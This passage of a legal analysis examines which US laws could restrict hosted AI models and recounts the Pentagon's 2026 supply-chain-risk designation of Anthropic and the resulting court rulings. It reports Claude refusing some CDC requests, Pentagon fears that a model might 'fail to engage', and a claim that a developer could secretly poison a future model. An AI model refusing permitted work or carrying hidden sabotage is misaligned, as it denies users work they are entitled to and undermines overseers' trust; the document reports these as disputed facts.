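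The rule affects hosted models only indirectly. Its text does not cover chips inside the United States, so it does not apply when a server in Virginia answers a prompt from a customer in Beijing. But if an American developer runs its model in Singapore, where its customers are could matter. The rule counts indirect access through an intermediary, according to another article in the National Law Review (2026), and WilmerHale warns that chip exporters may have to check whether a data center's permitted customers provide AI models to Chinese companies.

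In a dispute over hosted access, government lawyers could cite the chip rule as evidence that BIS no longer thinks remote use is beyond its power. The developer could answer that the chips in Singapore are physical goods, either exported from the United States or otherwise subject to American rules, while the model in Virginia has never left the country. A court could uphold most of the chip rule on that basis without deciding that an answer to a prompt is an export.

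## Could emergency powers or older secrecy laws be used instead?

Under IEEPA, the government would not have to prove that using a hosted model is an export. The statute also covers "transactions" and "dealings", and the Treasury Department already uses it in its Russia sanctions to restrict certain cloud-based services, according to the Harvard Law Review. But IEEPA has limits too, and President Trump's 2020 attempt to ban TikTok failed because of one of them.

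### What IEEPA requires

Before using IEEPA, the President must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The threat must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States. These requirements are not much of an obstacle in practice. In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI counted 71 emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, and IEEPA was the only or main statute invoked in 65 of them. Judges rarely question the declaration, but they do check whether the measures that follow stay within the statute. To address a new threat, the President must declare a new emergency.

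The President can then regulate or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest".

Biden's October 2023 order used IEEPA for one AI measure, relying on an emergency that President Obama had declared in April 2015 over cyberattacks from abroad. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any transaction that could let those customers train an advanced model useful for malicious hacking. The institute noted that this measure caused much less controversy than the order's use of the Defense Production Act. The rule covered foreigners renting American computers and would not have restricted any American developer's model.

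The president has continued to use IEEPA for security measures since the Supreme Court's tariff ruling in February 2026. On August 26, Trump invoked it to restrict foreign-made equipment for the electricity grid, according to Mondaq's *Trump Issues IEEPA Executive Order Addressing Risks Of Foreign-Produced Bulk-Power Equipment* (2026). The order also covers software, digital services and remote access to that equipment when certain foreign entities supply them.

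### Why foreign customers are easier to reach than American ones

When a developer in San Francisco sells a subscription to a law firm in Toronto, the transaction clearly involves a foreign interest. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the government could require American developers to undergo safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad. The government could also set safety conditions for foreign companies that want to sell models in the United States. Together these measures would amount to a partial licensing system.

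If the same developer sells access to a hospital in Ohio, no foreign party is involved. Government lawyers could still claim a foreign interest in the sale because, for example, a foreign fund owns shares in the developer. The phrase "any interest" is broad, but reading it that way would let a President use an emergency to control the domestic sales of almost any large American company. The Supreme Court would not find a power to impose tariffs in the word "regulate", so it is unlikely to accept such a broad reading of "any interest".

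The government would also have trouble tying a domestic ban to a foreign threat. Russian hackers who misuse an American model are plainly a foreign threat, but an American criminal who does the same is not, and neither is a model that causes an accident in the United States. Officials could reasonably argue that foreign hackers will get hold of any model sold to Americans, but that argument better supports checks on buyers than a ban on all sales.

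### The exception for informational materials

Even when a foreign customer is involved, IEEPA does not let the President restrict everything that crosses the border. The 1988 Berman Amendment exempts informational materials such as books and magazines. Congress passed it after officials seized such publications from countries under embargo and the Treasury restricted how Americans could pay for materials from Cuba. In 1994, Congress extended the exemption to newer media such as CD-ROMs.

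Under the exception, now at 50 U.S.C. § 1702(b)(3), the President's power does not include authority to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "information or informational materials". This applies whether or not the exchange is commercial, and "regardless of format or medium of transmission". Its examples include publications, films, photographs, artworks and news feeds.

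The President can still restrict some information. PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §1702*, an annotated copy of the statute, mentions items that two sections of an older export law already control to support nonproliferation or antiterrorism, and material that the espionage laws cover. Congress repealed most of that older law when it passed ECRA in 2018, so it is unclear whether the President can also restrict information controlled under ECRA. This question doesn't currently affect model weights, because no entry on the Commerce Department's control list names them.

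### How the exception stopped the TikTok ban

On August 6, 2020, Trump ordered the Commerce Secretary to list prohibited transactions with ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. His main concerns were that China might obtain data about the app's more than 100 million American users and might use the app to spread propaganda. The department's list barred app stores from distributing TikTok starting September 27, and barred companies from hosting it or carrying its traffic starting November 12.

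TikTok sued in Washington, and Judge Carl Nichols blocked the app-store ban on the day it was due to start. Three people who made a living from TikTok videos sued in Pennsylvania, where a second judge blocked the whole list of restrictions on October 30. Nichols also blocked the whole list on December 7.

The government mainly argued in both courts that its list covered only deals between businesses, so any effect on users' videos was incidental. Both judges rejected this argument, but for different reasons, and the difference matters for AI.

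In *Marland v. Trump* (2020), Judge Wendy Beetlestone of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania looked at the effect of the ban. Before 1988, the government had routinely defended embargoes by arguing that they burdened publications only incidentally. Beetlestone held that Congress had added the word "indirectly" to end that practice. The ban indirectly regulated informational materials, whatever officials had intended, because it would stop Americans from exchanging videos with hundreds of millions of people abroad. ASIL Insights (2021) describes Beetlestone as looking beyond the government's insistence that it was regulating only commercial deals.

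Nichols thought intentions did matter. In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2020), he reasoned that officials cannot regulate something "indirectly" unless they are aiming at it. He therefore read the officials' documents explaining the ban. They wanted to stop propaganda from entering the country and data from leaving it. The department's own memo defined that data to include text, images, video and audio, so both aims concerned informational materials. Nichols compared the ban to shutting down the New York Times, which might be lawful if the newspaper were smuggling drugs along with its papers, but not if officials wanted to stop the news.

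Nichols also found that the department had probably acted arbitrarily. Trump had separately ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, and the department never considered whether a sale would solve the problem. Nichols held that courts can review an agency's use of IEEPA under the Administrative Procedure Act, whereas Congress exempted most action under ECRA from that review. By the same reasoning, a department that used IEEPA to cut off every foreign user of an AI model would have to explain why it did not limit the ban to users in a few hostile countries.

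Both rulings were preliminary, and President Biden revoked the TikTok order in June 2021 before an appeals court ruled. In the Pennsylvania case, the government objected that the ruling would create an "IEEPA-free zone" for companies that carry information. Congress later dealt with TikTok in a separate statute, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2025.

### Would the exception protect an AI model?

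A model's answers are mostly text, and sending text abroad looks like exporting information. In June 2026, the company Legion Legaltech argued in a lawsuit against Lutnick's order that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials. The argument would be more useful against an order under IEEPA, because IEEPA has an exception for informational materials and the export regulations have no identical one.

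The developer would have a strong case under Beetlestone's test. An order cutting off all foreign users would stop a very large flow of text across the border, even if officials only wanted to prevent hacking.

Under Nichols's test, the result would depend on what officials put in writing. In 2014, Congress let Presidents use IEEPA against people who carry out economic espionage online, and Nichols accepted that fighting such espionage is a legitimate aim. An order might survive if it named foreign hacking as its target and left other uses of the model alone. An order to stop the model from giving foreigners hacking instructions would be harder to defend, because instructions are information. Government lawyers would reply that working attack code is closer to a tool than to a publication.

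The government's best argument comes from *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), a case about Iran in which a federal appeals court upheld a Treasury rule that leaves out of the exception anything "not fully created and in existence" when the deal is made. Under the court's reasoning, the President may restrict material made to order for one buyer but not mass-produced material. The government could argue that a chatbot's answer to a lawyer in Toronto falls outside the exception because the model writes it only when the lawyer asks, and for that lawyer alone.

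This argument has three weaknesses. The court in *Amirnazmi* deferred to the Treasury's interpretation, and since *Loper Bright* other courts would have to decide the question for themselves. Nichols criticized the same Treasury rule as inconsistent with the statute. And Beetlestone thought the distinction was meant to protect a "robust exchange" of information, so she refused to apply it to TikTok, which had 700 million users. The developer of a popular chatbot could make the same claim, but its case is less obvious because TikTok's users were sending their videos to the public, while a chatbot gives a private answer to one customer.

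Published weights easily pass the test in *Amirnazmi* because they are complete before anyone downloads them and every user gets the same file. But they may not count as "information" under the statute, since people can't read them. The congressional report on the 1994 change says that no embargo may restrict information that the First Amendment protects, so a court would probably decide this question together with the question of whether weights are protected speech.

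IEEPA also protects personal communications that do not transfer anything of value. The government argued that TikTok profits from its users' messages. Nichols answered that telephone companies and the post office profit too, and that the test is whether the people communicating exchange something of value. This exception helps AI developers less, since a question to a chatbot is not obviously a personal communication, and many customers pay for the answer.

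The safest use of IEEPA would be to sanction particular foreigners. If the President blocked transactions with a named hacking group, an American developer would have to close the group's accounts. The group would lose access to information, but only as a side effect of a ban on all business with it. Beetlestone left room for an asset freeze if its effect on information is remote enough. In *Walsh v. Brady* (1991), an appeals court upheld a ban on spending money on travel to Cuba, even though the ban kept a businessman from going there to arrange poster imports.

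### Executive Order 13873

A President who wanted to act quickly could rely on an emergency already declared. In Executive Order 13873, signed on May 15, 2019, Trump declared one over foreign adversaries that exploit weaknesses in American information and communications technology. The order lets the Commerce Department block transactions in this technology if they would create national security risks. Trump cited it as a basis for the TikTok order.

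The 2019 declaration is a poor basis for restricting an American model. The Harvard Law Review notes that it was designed for imports, and that agencies must determine which countries or persons are foreign adversaries. That description fits a Chinese company that offers a hosted model to American businesses well, but it doesn't fit Anthropic or a Canadian who uses Claude. The creators who sued over TikTok argued that even the TikTok order addressed a different threat from the 2019 declaration and needed its own emergency, but Judge Beetlestone did not have to decide that. An order keeping American models from foreigners would be much further from the declaration, so the President would be wise to declare a new emergency.

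### The wartime communications power

Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. § 606) is one of the few old statutes that would let a President shut down equipment inside the country. In a war or a proclaimed national emergency, section 606(c) allows the President to close or take over radio stations. It also covers any device that emits radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Congress added these devices in 1951 because it feared that enemy bombers would follow radio signals to American cities.

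Computers emit radiation in that range, so the Institute for Law & AI thinks "device" could arguably cover most of the servers that run AI models. The main obstacle is the requirement that the device be suitable as a navigational aid. An AI model can plan a route, but the statute refers to devices whose signals a bomber could follow. The institute called the use of section 606(c) on AI "completely unprecedented". Section 606(d) covers facilities for wire communication, which seems closer to the internet, but it requires a state or threat of war. Even if the President could close a data center under section 606, doing so would also cut off its other users.

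### Arms export law

The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 lets the President control the import and export of "defense articles and defense services" (22 U.S.C. § 2778). The State Department keeps the list of these items, and Congress barred courts from reviewing a decision to put something on it. A "defense service" includes helping a foreign person develop or use a defense article. If a foreign army used a hosted model to help design a missile, the developer might have provided such a service without exporting the model.

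Congress wrote the law to control weapons sales. The institute describes the State Department's rules as covering items with strictly military applications, and a chatbot that most customers use for contracts and homework is hard to describe that way. However, the department treated strong encryption software as a munition until 1996, so an item with civilian uses can still be listed. Listing a model trained to choose missile targets would be much easier to justify than listing Fable 5. Like ECRA, the law would not let officials stop ordinary sales to Americans.

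### Nuclear secrets

The Atomic Energy Act, first passed in 1946 to keep the atomic bomb secret, restricts even information created outside the government. "Restricted Data" includes all data on the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons". The act forbids people to disclose this data if they have reason to believe it will be used to harm the United States or give a foreign country an advantage. The Energy Department already runs a permit system for access to the data, and the Attorney General can ask a court to stop a violation before it happens.

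A capable model might work out restricted data from public sources. The institute therefore imagined a regulation that would count any model that failed certain safety tests as likely to produce such data and require its developer to get a permit. The government would have to show that the developer had reason to believe the model would be used for harm. It would also have to defend the permit requirement as a limit on speech, as it had to defend its 1979 attempt to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb.

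The act is also too narrow for most of the risks that worry officials, such as a model that breaks into power grids or designs a virus. If a model did give out bomb designs, that would not justify keeping the whole model off the market, because the natural remedy would be to make the developer block those answers.

### Secret patents

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 (35 U.S.C. § 181), the Patent Office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defense agency concludes that publishing it would harm national security. An order lasts up to a year in peacetime, and the government can renew it. Inventors can claim compensation. The act made permanent a system that Congress created during the First World War to keep military inventions from the enemy.

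The Patent Office learns of an invention when someone applies for a patent, so if an AI developer keeps its training methods as trade secrets, officials have no application to act on. If the developer did apply, an order could stop it from publishing the method, but selling hosted access to a model does not normally disclose how the developer trained it.

No statute treats advanced AI research as secret from the start, the way the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear weapons. Mark and Scher examined a classification scheme for AI research that new legislation could create.

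### Consumer protection

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Congress added those words in 1938 to protect consumers. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. It is deceptive if it involves a material claim or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers.

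The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act on domestic sales without an emergency or a foreign customer. It has used section 5 of the FTC Act to make companies improve their data security, usually through settlements, several of which required companies to delete models built with illegally collected data. The commission could easily bring a case against a developer that advertised safeguards it knew to be useless. It could also argue that releasing a dangerous model without standard precautions is unfair, because the law covers likely injuries and criminals' foreseeable misuse of a product.

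That second argument is much weaker. Requiring every developer to get the commission's approval before a release would be a very large power to derive from the word "unfair" in Section 5. That section protects consumers, and the victims of an attack on a power grid may never have used the model. The commission also proceeds one company at a time and has little experience with weapons or espionage.

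### The candidates compared

| Law | What it could reach | What it could not reach | Used on an AI model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | Sales to foreign customers, especially named hostile ones | Purely domestic sales; informational materials | Not to restrict one. A 2024 proposal covered foreigners who rent computers to train models |
| Executive Order 13873 (under IEEPA) | Technology from foreign adversaries, such as a Chinese hosted model | American models sold at home or abroad | No known use |
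| Communications Act, § 606 | Possibly data centers, in a war or emergency | Published weights already on people's own computers | No |
| Arms Export Control Act | Exports of models built for military use, and some help to foreign forces | Ordinary domestic sales | No known use |
| Atomic Energy Act | Answers that reveal nuclear weapons data | Hacking, biology and most other risks | No known use |
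| Invention Secrecy Act | Methods described in a patent application | Trade secrets; access to a finished model | Unclear, because the orders are often not public |
| FTC Act, § 5 | False safety claims; some practices that injure consumers | Approval of every release in advance | Yes, on smaller models, through settlements |

### An early ranking, and what has changed

The Institute for Law & AI's 2024 survey ranked existing laws by how useful they were likely to be for overseeing AI. The Defense Production Act came first and export controls second, followed by IEEPA, conditions on federal funding and the FTC's powers. Section 606 and the Atomic Energy Act were among the less promising options. The institute did not estimate how likely courts were to uphold the use of any of these laws, because too much depended on the details.

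Export controls now rank first among these powers, because they are the only one officials have used to take a frontier model offline, and most of the Defense Production Act may soon lapse. Conditions on federal money also turned out to matter. The institute had imagined agencies using them to impose safety limits on developers, but the Pentagon tried to use them to remove a developer's limits.

The more inventive legal theories are now less attractive because an agency can no longer expect courts to defer to it when it reads "navigational aid" to include a chatbot, or "unfair" to include an unlicensed release. The courts have ruled out IEEPA only for tariffs, and it may now be a better basis than BIS's current export regulations for restricting particular foreign customers' access to hosted models.

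None of these laws gives officials a clear way to delay a dangerous model's release in the United States for a few weeks while they examine it. A July 2026 article in War on the Rocks called the government's current tools blunt and its procedures opaque, and argued for a new review agency with emergency powers that Congress would write for AI.

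## Can the government exclude a developer as a supply-chain risk?

Officials can refuse to buy a developer's model even when they can't stop the developer from selling it, and procurement law sometimes lets them bar their contractors from using it. The Pentagon did both to Anthropic in March 2026, designating it a supply-chain risk under two statutes. A federal judge in California threw out the designation under one statute in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other in September.

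### The contract dispute

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

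In fall 2025, the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" by the department and its contractors. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

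Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, thought Anthropic was claiming a role in military operations. He said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Officials also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an overseas operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that press reports in the court record identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

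When Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, he set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. On February 26, Amodei said publicly that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to his terms. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk. He added that no business working with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal designations followed on March 3.

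### Two statutes with different definitions

Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that Hegseth signed two designation letters that day. One cited Section 3252, which Congress wrote in 2010 because it feared that a globalized technology industry left military systems open to attack. The other cited the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which applies across federal purchasing.

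Under both laws, the official must conclude in writing that national security requires excluding the supplier to reduce a supply-chain risk, and that no milder step would reasonably work. But the laws define the risk differently:

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
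| The effect | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system's function | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's function |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology that agencies buy or their contractors use |
| Notice to the supplier | No advance notice required | Advance notice and a chance to respond, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action |
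| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |

Hegseth invoked FASCSA's exception for urgent cases, so Anthropic had no chance to respond before the designation took effect. The Pentagon later reconsidered the designation and reaffirmed it on June 3, according to *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026).

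### The California ruling

In California, Anthropic challenged the Section 3252 designation, Trump's order to the agencies, and Hegseth's ban on doing business with the company. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked all three on March 26 and ruled against them on August 27.

Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in Section 3252. In her view, the law concerns covert acts and hacks, whereas Anthropic had argued openly about contract terms. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions had described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on particular terms.

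The Pentagon's case for a sabotage risk rested on a four-page memo of March 2, in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic answered with evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, and that the Pentagon and cloud companies test each new model first. The government did not dispute this evidence. Its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model. Lin replied that many software suppliers could try the same thing, and that Anthropic differed from them only because it had questioned the Pentagon and explained its refusal in public.

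Lin also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. It was supposed to discuss the less intrusive measures it had considered in its notices to Congress, but it discussed none. A regulation requires a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. On March 4, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin treated the email as further evidence that the Pentagon's stated reasons were a pretext.

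To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that:

- it had engaged in protected speech;
- the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from continuing to speak;
- its speech was a substantial motive for those actions.

Lin found evidence of the motive in the government's own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael's memo said the risk grew when the company began behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

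The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin was not persuaded, because the two limits had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised Anthropic and cleared it for classified work. The record contained no mention of a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

Courts give the government more freedom to respond to speech when it is managing its own employees and contractors. Lin held that this more lenient test did not apply because the ban covered the whole government and private dealings with military suppliers, which went far beyond managing a contract. She concluded that the government would have lost under that test too.

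Lin also ruled that the government had denied Anthropic, an American company, due process by labeling it a national security risk and taking away its right to compete for government work without first giving reasons or hearing a reply. The government may act first when a case is urgent, but Lin saw no urgency, partly because the Pentagon decides when to deploy any new model. She relied heavily on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, about the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies". Under *Hesai*, the government normally has to notify a company, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond before labeling it a security risk.

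Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had no power to order every agency to drop its products. Lin cited the steel-seizure case and found that Anthropic had not shown that the order clearly exceeded the President's constitutional authority. She still barred agencies from carrying out the order because she had found that it was retaliatory and denied Anthropic due process. Her ruling does not make the Pentagon buy Claude or stop it from lawfully ending its contracts with Anthropic.

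### How the D.C. Circuit read "manipulate"

On April 8, three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while they considered the challenge to it. In their order, quoted in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict.

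On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (the Defense Department's new name). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined.

Anthropic argued that FASCSA covers only hostile acts. In the statute, "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so the company argued that "manipulate" must also mean something hostile. Judge Katsas used a neutral dictionary definition, "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). He also read "deny" neutrally, as "to decline to grant or allow".

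Under those definitions, Anthropic's ordinary work on Claude met the test. Anthropic deliberately shapes how the model operates by training it to refuse certain tasks, and a refusal denies the user a function. According to RedState, Katsas called this a "certainty", not just a risk. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the statute applies to a supplier's conduct regardless of motive.

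The majority also thought the Pentagon had practical reasons to worry. Claude's restrictions had stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked. In one such incident in 2025, described in Lin's order, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The majority added that the dispute over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. In a passage quoted by MeriTalk, Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage".

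Anthropic said the Pentagon could have ended its contract without labeling it a security threat. According to the National Law Review, Katsas answered that ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have stigmatized the company just as much. He doubted that the label had done much harm, since Anthropic's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion. He also accepted Hegseth's choice of a "clean break" over a slow and expensive review of each system that used Claude.

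The majority rejected both constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. The Pentagon had never punished the company during years of such advocacy, and it kept negotiating even after Anthropic published articles calling for limits. On due process, the majority thought prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the designation afterwards were enough, because the Pentagon had a legitimate need to act quickly.

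### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She had said at the May hearing that she saw no evidence of "maliciousness" by the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Henderson applied the common rule of interpretation that a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things similar to the items before it. "Otherwise manipulate" would then mean deceptive, intentionally subversive acts. She thought the law's history supported this, because Congress had been concerned with "nefarious actors". She warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor in a dispute over terms must agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

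The statute's wording helps the Pentagon in two ways. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, and it wrote "any person" where the older law says "an adversary". But the wording also helps the developer. If "manipulate" covers every deliberate design choice, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" add almost nothing, and judges usually avoid readings that make words in a statute redundant.

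Henderson's reading also avoids some odd results. The National Law Review points out that on the majority's reading, a software company could be a supply-chain risk because it can send out updates or cut off customers who don't pay. The Pentagon would still have to find that excluding the company was necessary and that no milder measure would work, but those requirements offer limited protection if courts defer to the Pentagon as much as the majority did.

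The Pentagon's concern does not depend on sabotage. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential product. Anthropic's supporters can answer that the Pentagon could have avoided the problem by switching suppliers, which Anthropic had offered to help it do.

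The government told Lin that this would not be enough, because Claude could still reach military systems through other companies' products. The concern is reasonable, since contractors do build Claude into what they sell. Lin answered that Michael's memo had never mentioned this risk, and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded companies.

### Do the two rulings conflict?

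Both courts could be right, because the statutes are worded differently. A developer that openly disagrees over contract terms is hard to describe as "an adversary" who may "subvert" a system, but easier to describe as "any person" who may "manipulate" one. The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

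The courts also described Anthropic's control over Claude differently. Lin found that the two limits on military use existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. Katsas relied on Anthropic's ability to train such limits into a model. Both can be accurate, because Anthropic can't change a model the military already has but could train the next one to refuse more tasks. But the two descriptions lead to different estimates of the danger. Lin gave more weight to the Pentagon's testing, which could reveal new refusals before the Pentagon relies on a model.

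Lin found that the Section 3252 designation punished Anthropic for its speech, but the D.C. Circuit found that a designation Hegseth signed the same day, over the same dispute, did not. The difference in the statutes' wording can't explain this disagreement, because the First Amendment applies whichever statute he cites.

This is partly because Lin was also reviewing Trump's order and the ban on private business, which were much broader and came with public insults. But she found the same motive in the designation documents themselves. The courts therefore disagree about why Hegseth acted, which is a question of fact.

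He may have had both motives, in which case the question is whether he would have designated Anthropic over its contract terms alone. The Pentagon had accepted the same limits for two years without calling them a security risk, which supports Lin. But it had not previously asked for "all lawful uses" and been refused, which supports the D.C. Circuit.

The due process rulings are also hard to reconcile. FASCSA has an exception for urgent cases, but a statute can't excuse the government from a constitutional duty, so the Pentagon still needed a good reason to act before hearing from Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes that Anthropic pointed to a contradiction, since the Pentagon required it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while barring contractors from using it. The government could answer that removing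 software from military systems takes time even when the risk is urgent. That explains the six months, but not why the Pentagon couldn't have spent a week or two hearing Anthropic's response first.

### What a designation forbids

A FASCSA designation restricts purchasing by letting an agency refuse contracts with a supplier and bar its contractors from using that supplier in their work for the agency. After Hegseth's decision, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered all Anthropic products removed from the department's systems within 180 days and told contractors not to use them in Pentagon work.

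The designation does not stop Anthropic from training a model, releasing it or selling it to the public. A defense contractor may also use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the April order discussed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). An aircraft maker, for example, could not use Claude to write software for a fighter jet under a Pentagon contract, but could use it to design an airliner.

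Hegseth's February post went much further by telling military suppliers to stop all business with Anthropic. The government later conceded in court that no statute authorized this, and Lin ruled it unlawful. She also barred agencies from enforcing Trump's government-wide order, so civilian agencies may still buy Claude. Even the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in April, according to news reports that Lin cited.

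The limits are less clear in practice. The ban reaches contractors through a standard clause, FAR 52.204-30, which forbids them to provide or use an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". The National Law Review asks whether this covers a payroll tool that runs on Claude, or software with Claude built in that a contractor's whole staff uses. Some contractors may stop using Anthropic's products entirely to be safe.

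A designation can therefore cause a company to lose business that the law does not restrict. Anthropic told Lin that more than 100 corporate customers had contacted it with doubts about working with the company. It estimated that the full set of measures would cost it at least half its revenue from defense contractors and related customers, and several billion dollars in 2026 alone.

### Where the cases stand

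On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* describes four arguments in the petition:

- The majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor".
- Hegseth bypassed FASCSA's requirements for notice and a response, and the majority wrongly treated this as harmless.
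- The ruling conflicts with the D.C. Circuit's earlier decisions on due process.
- The majority ignored plain evidence of retaliation.

Several groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic on October 20. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials signed one brief, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and Jake Sullivan, a former national security adviser. They argued that the Pentagon supplied its reasons only after Hegseth had announced his decision. They also warned that developers will have less reason to build safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians also supported rehearing.

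On the other side, a Trump-aligned think tank urged the court on November 10 to leave the ruling in place, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). The government filed its opposition on November 18, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

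That argument matters because a full appeals court normally rehears a case only if it is exceptionally important or conflicts with earlier decisions. The government's position is difficult because the majority's definition is so broad that it could affect any company that sells software to a federal agency. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings favoring the executive branch.

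As of December 5, 2026, no decision on the petition had become public, and the FASCSA designation remained in force. If the full court refuses to rehear the case, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take it.

In the California case, the government appealed Lin's temporary order to the Ninth Circuit on April 2. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. No appeal from Lin's August ruling had become public by December 5.

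## Is pre-release review voluntary if refusal invites an order?

Officials can sometimes get what they want by asking, without using any of these laws. A request needs no statutory authority as long as the developer can refuse it. In June 2026, the Trump administration began building a review system for frontier models that relies on requests. Ten days later, its export order against Anthropic showed what could happen to a developer that didn't cooperate.

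### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

President Trump signed the order on June 2. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days with each model, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Trump delayed signing it after objections from the industry and David Sacks, and the final order cut the period to 30 days.

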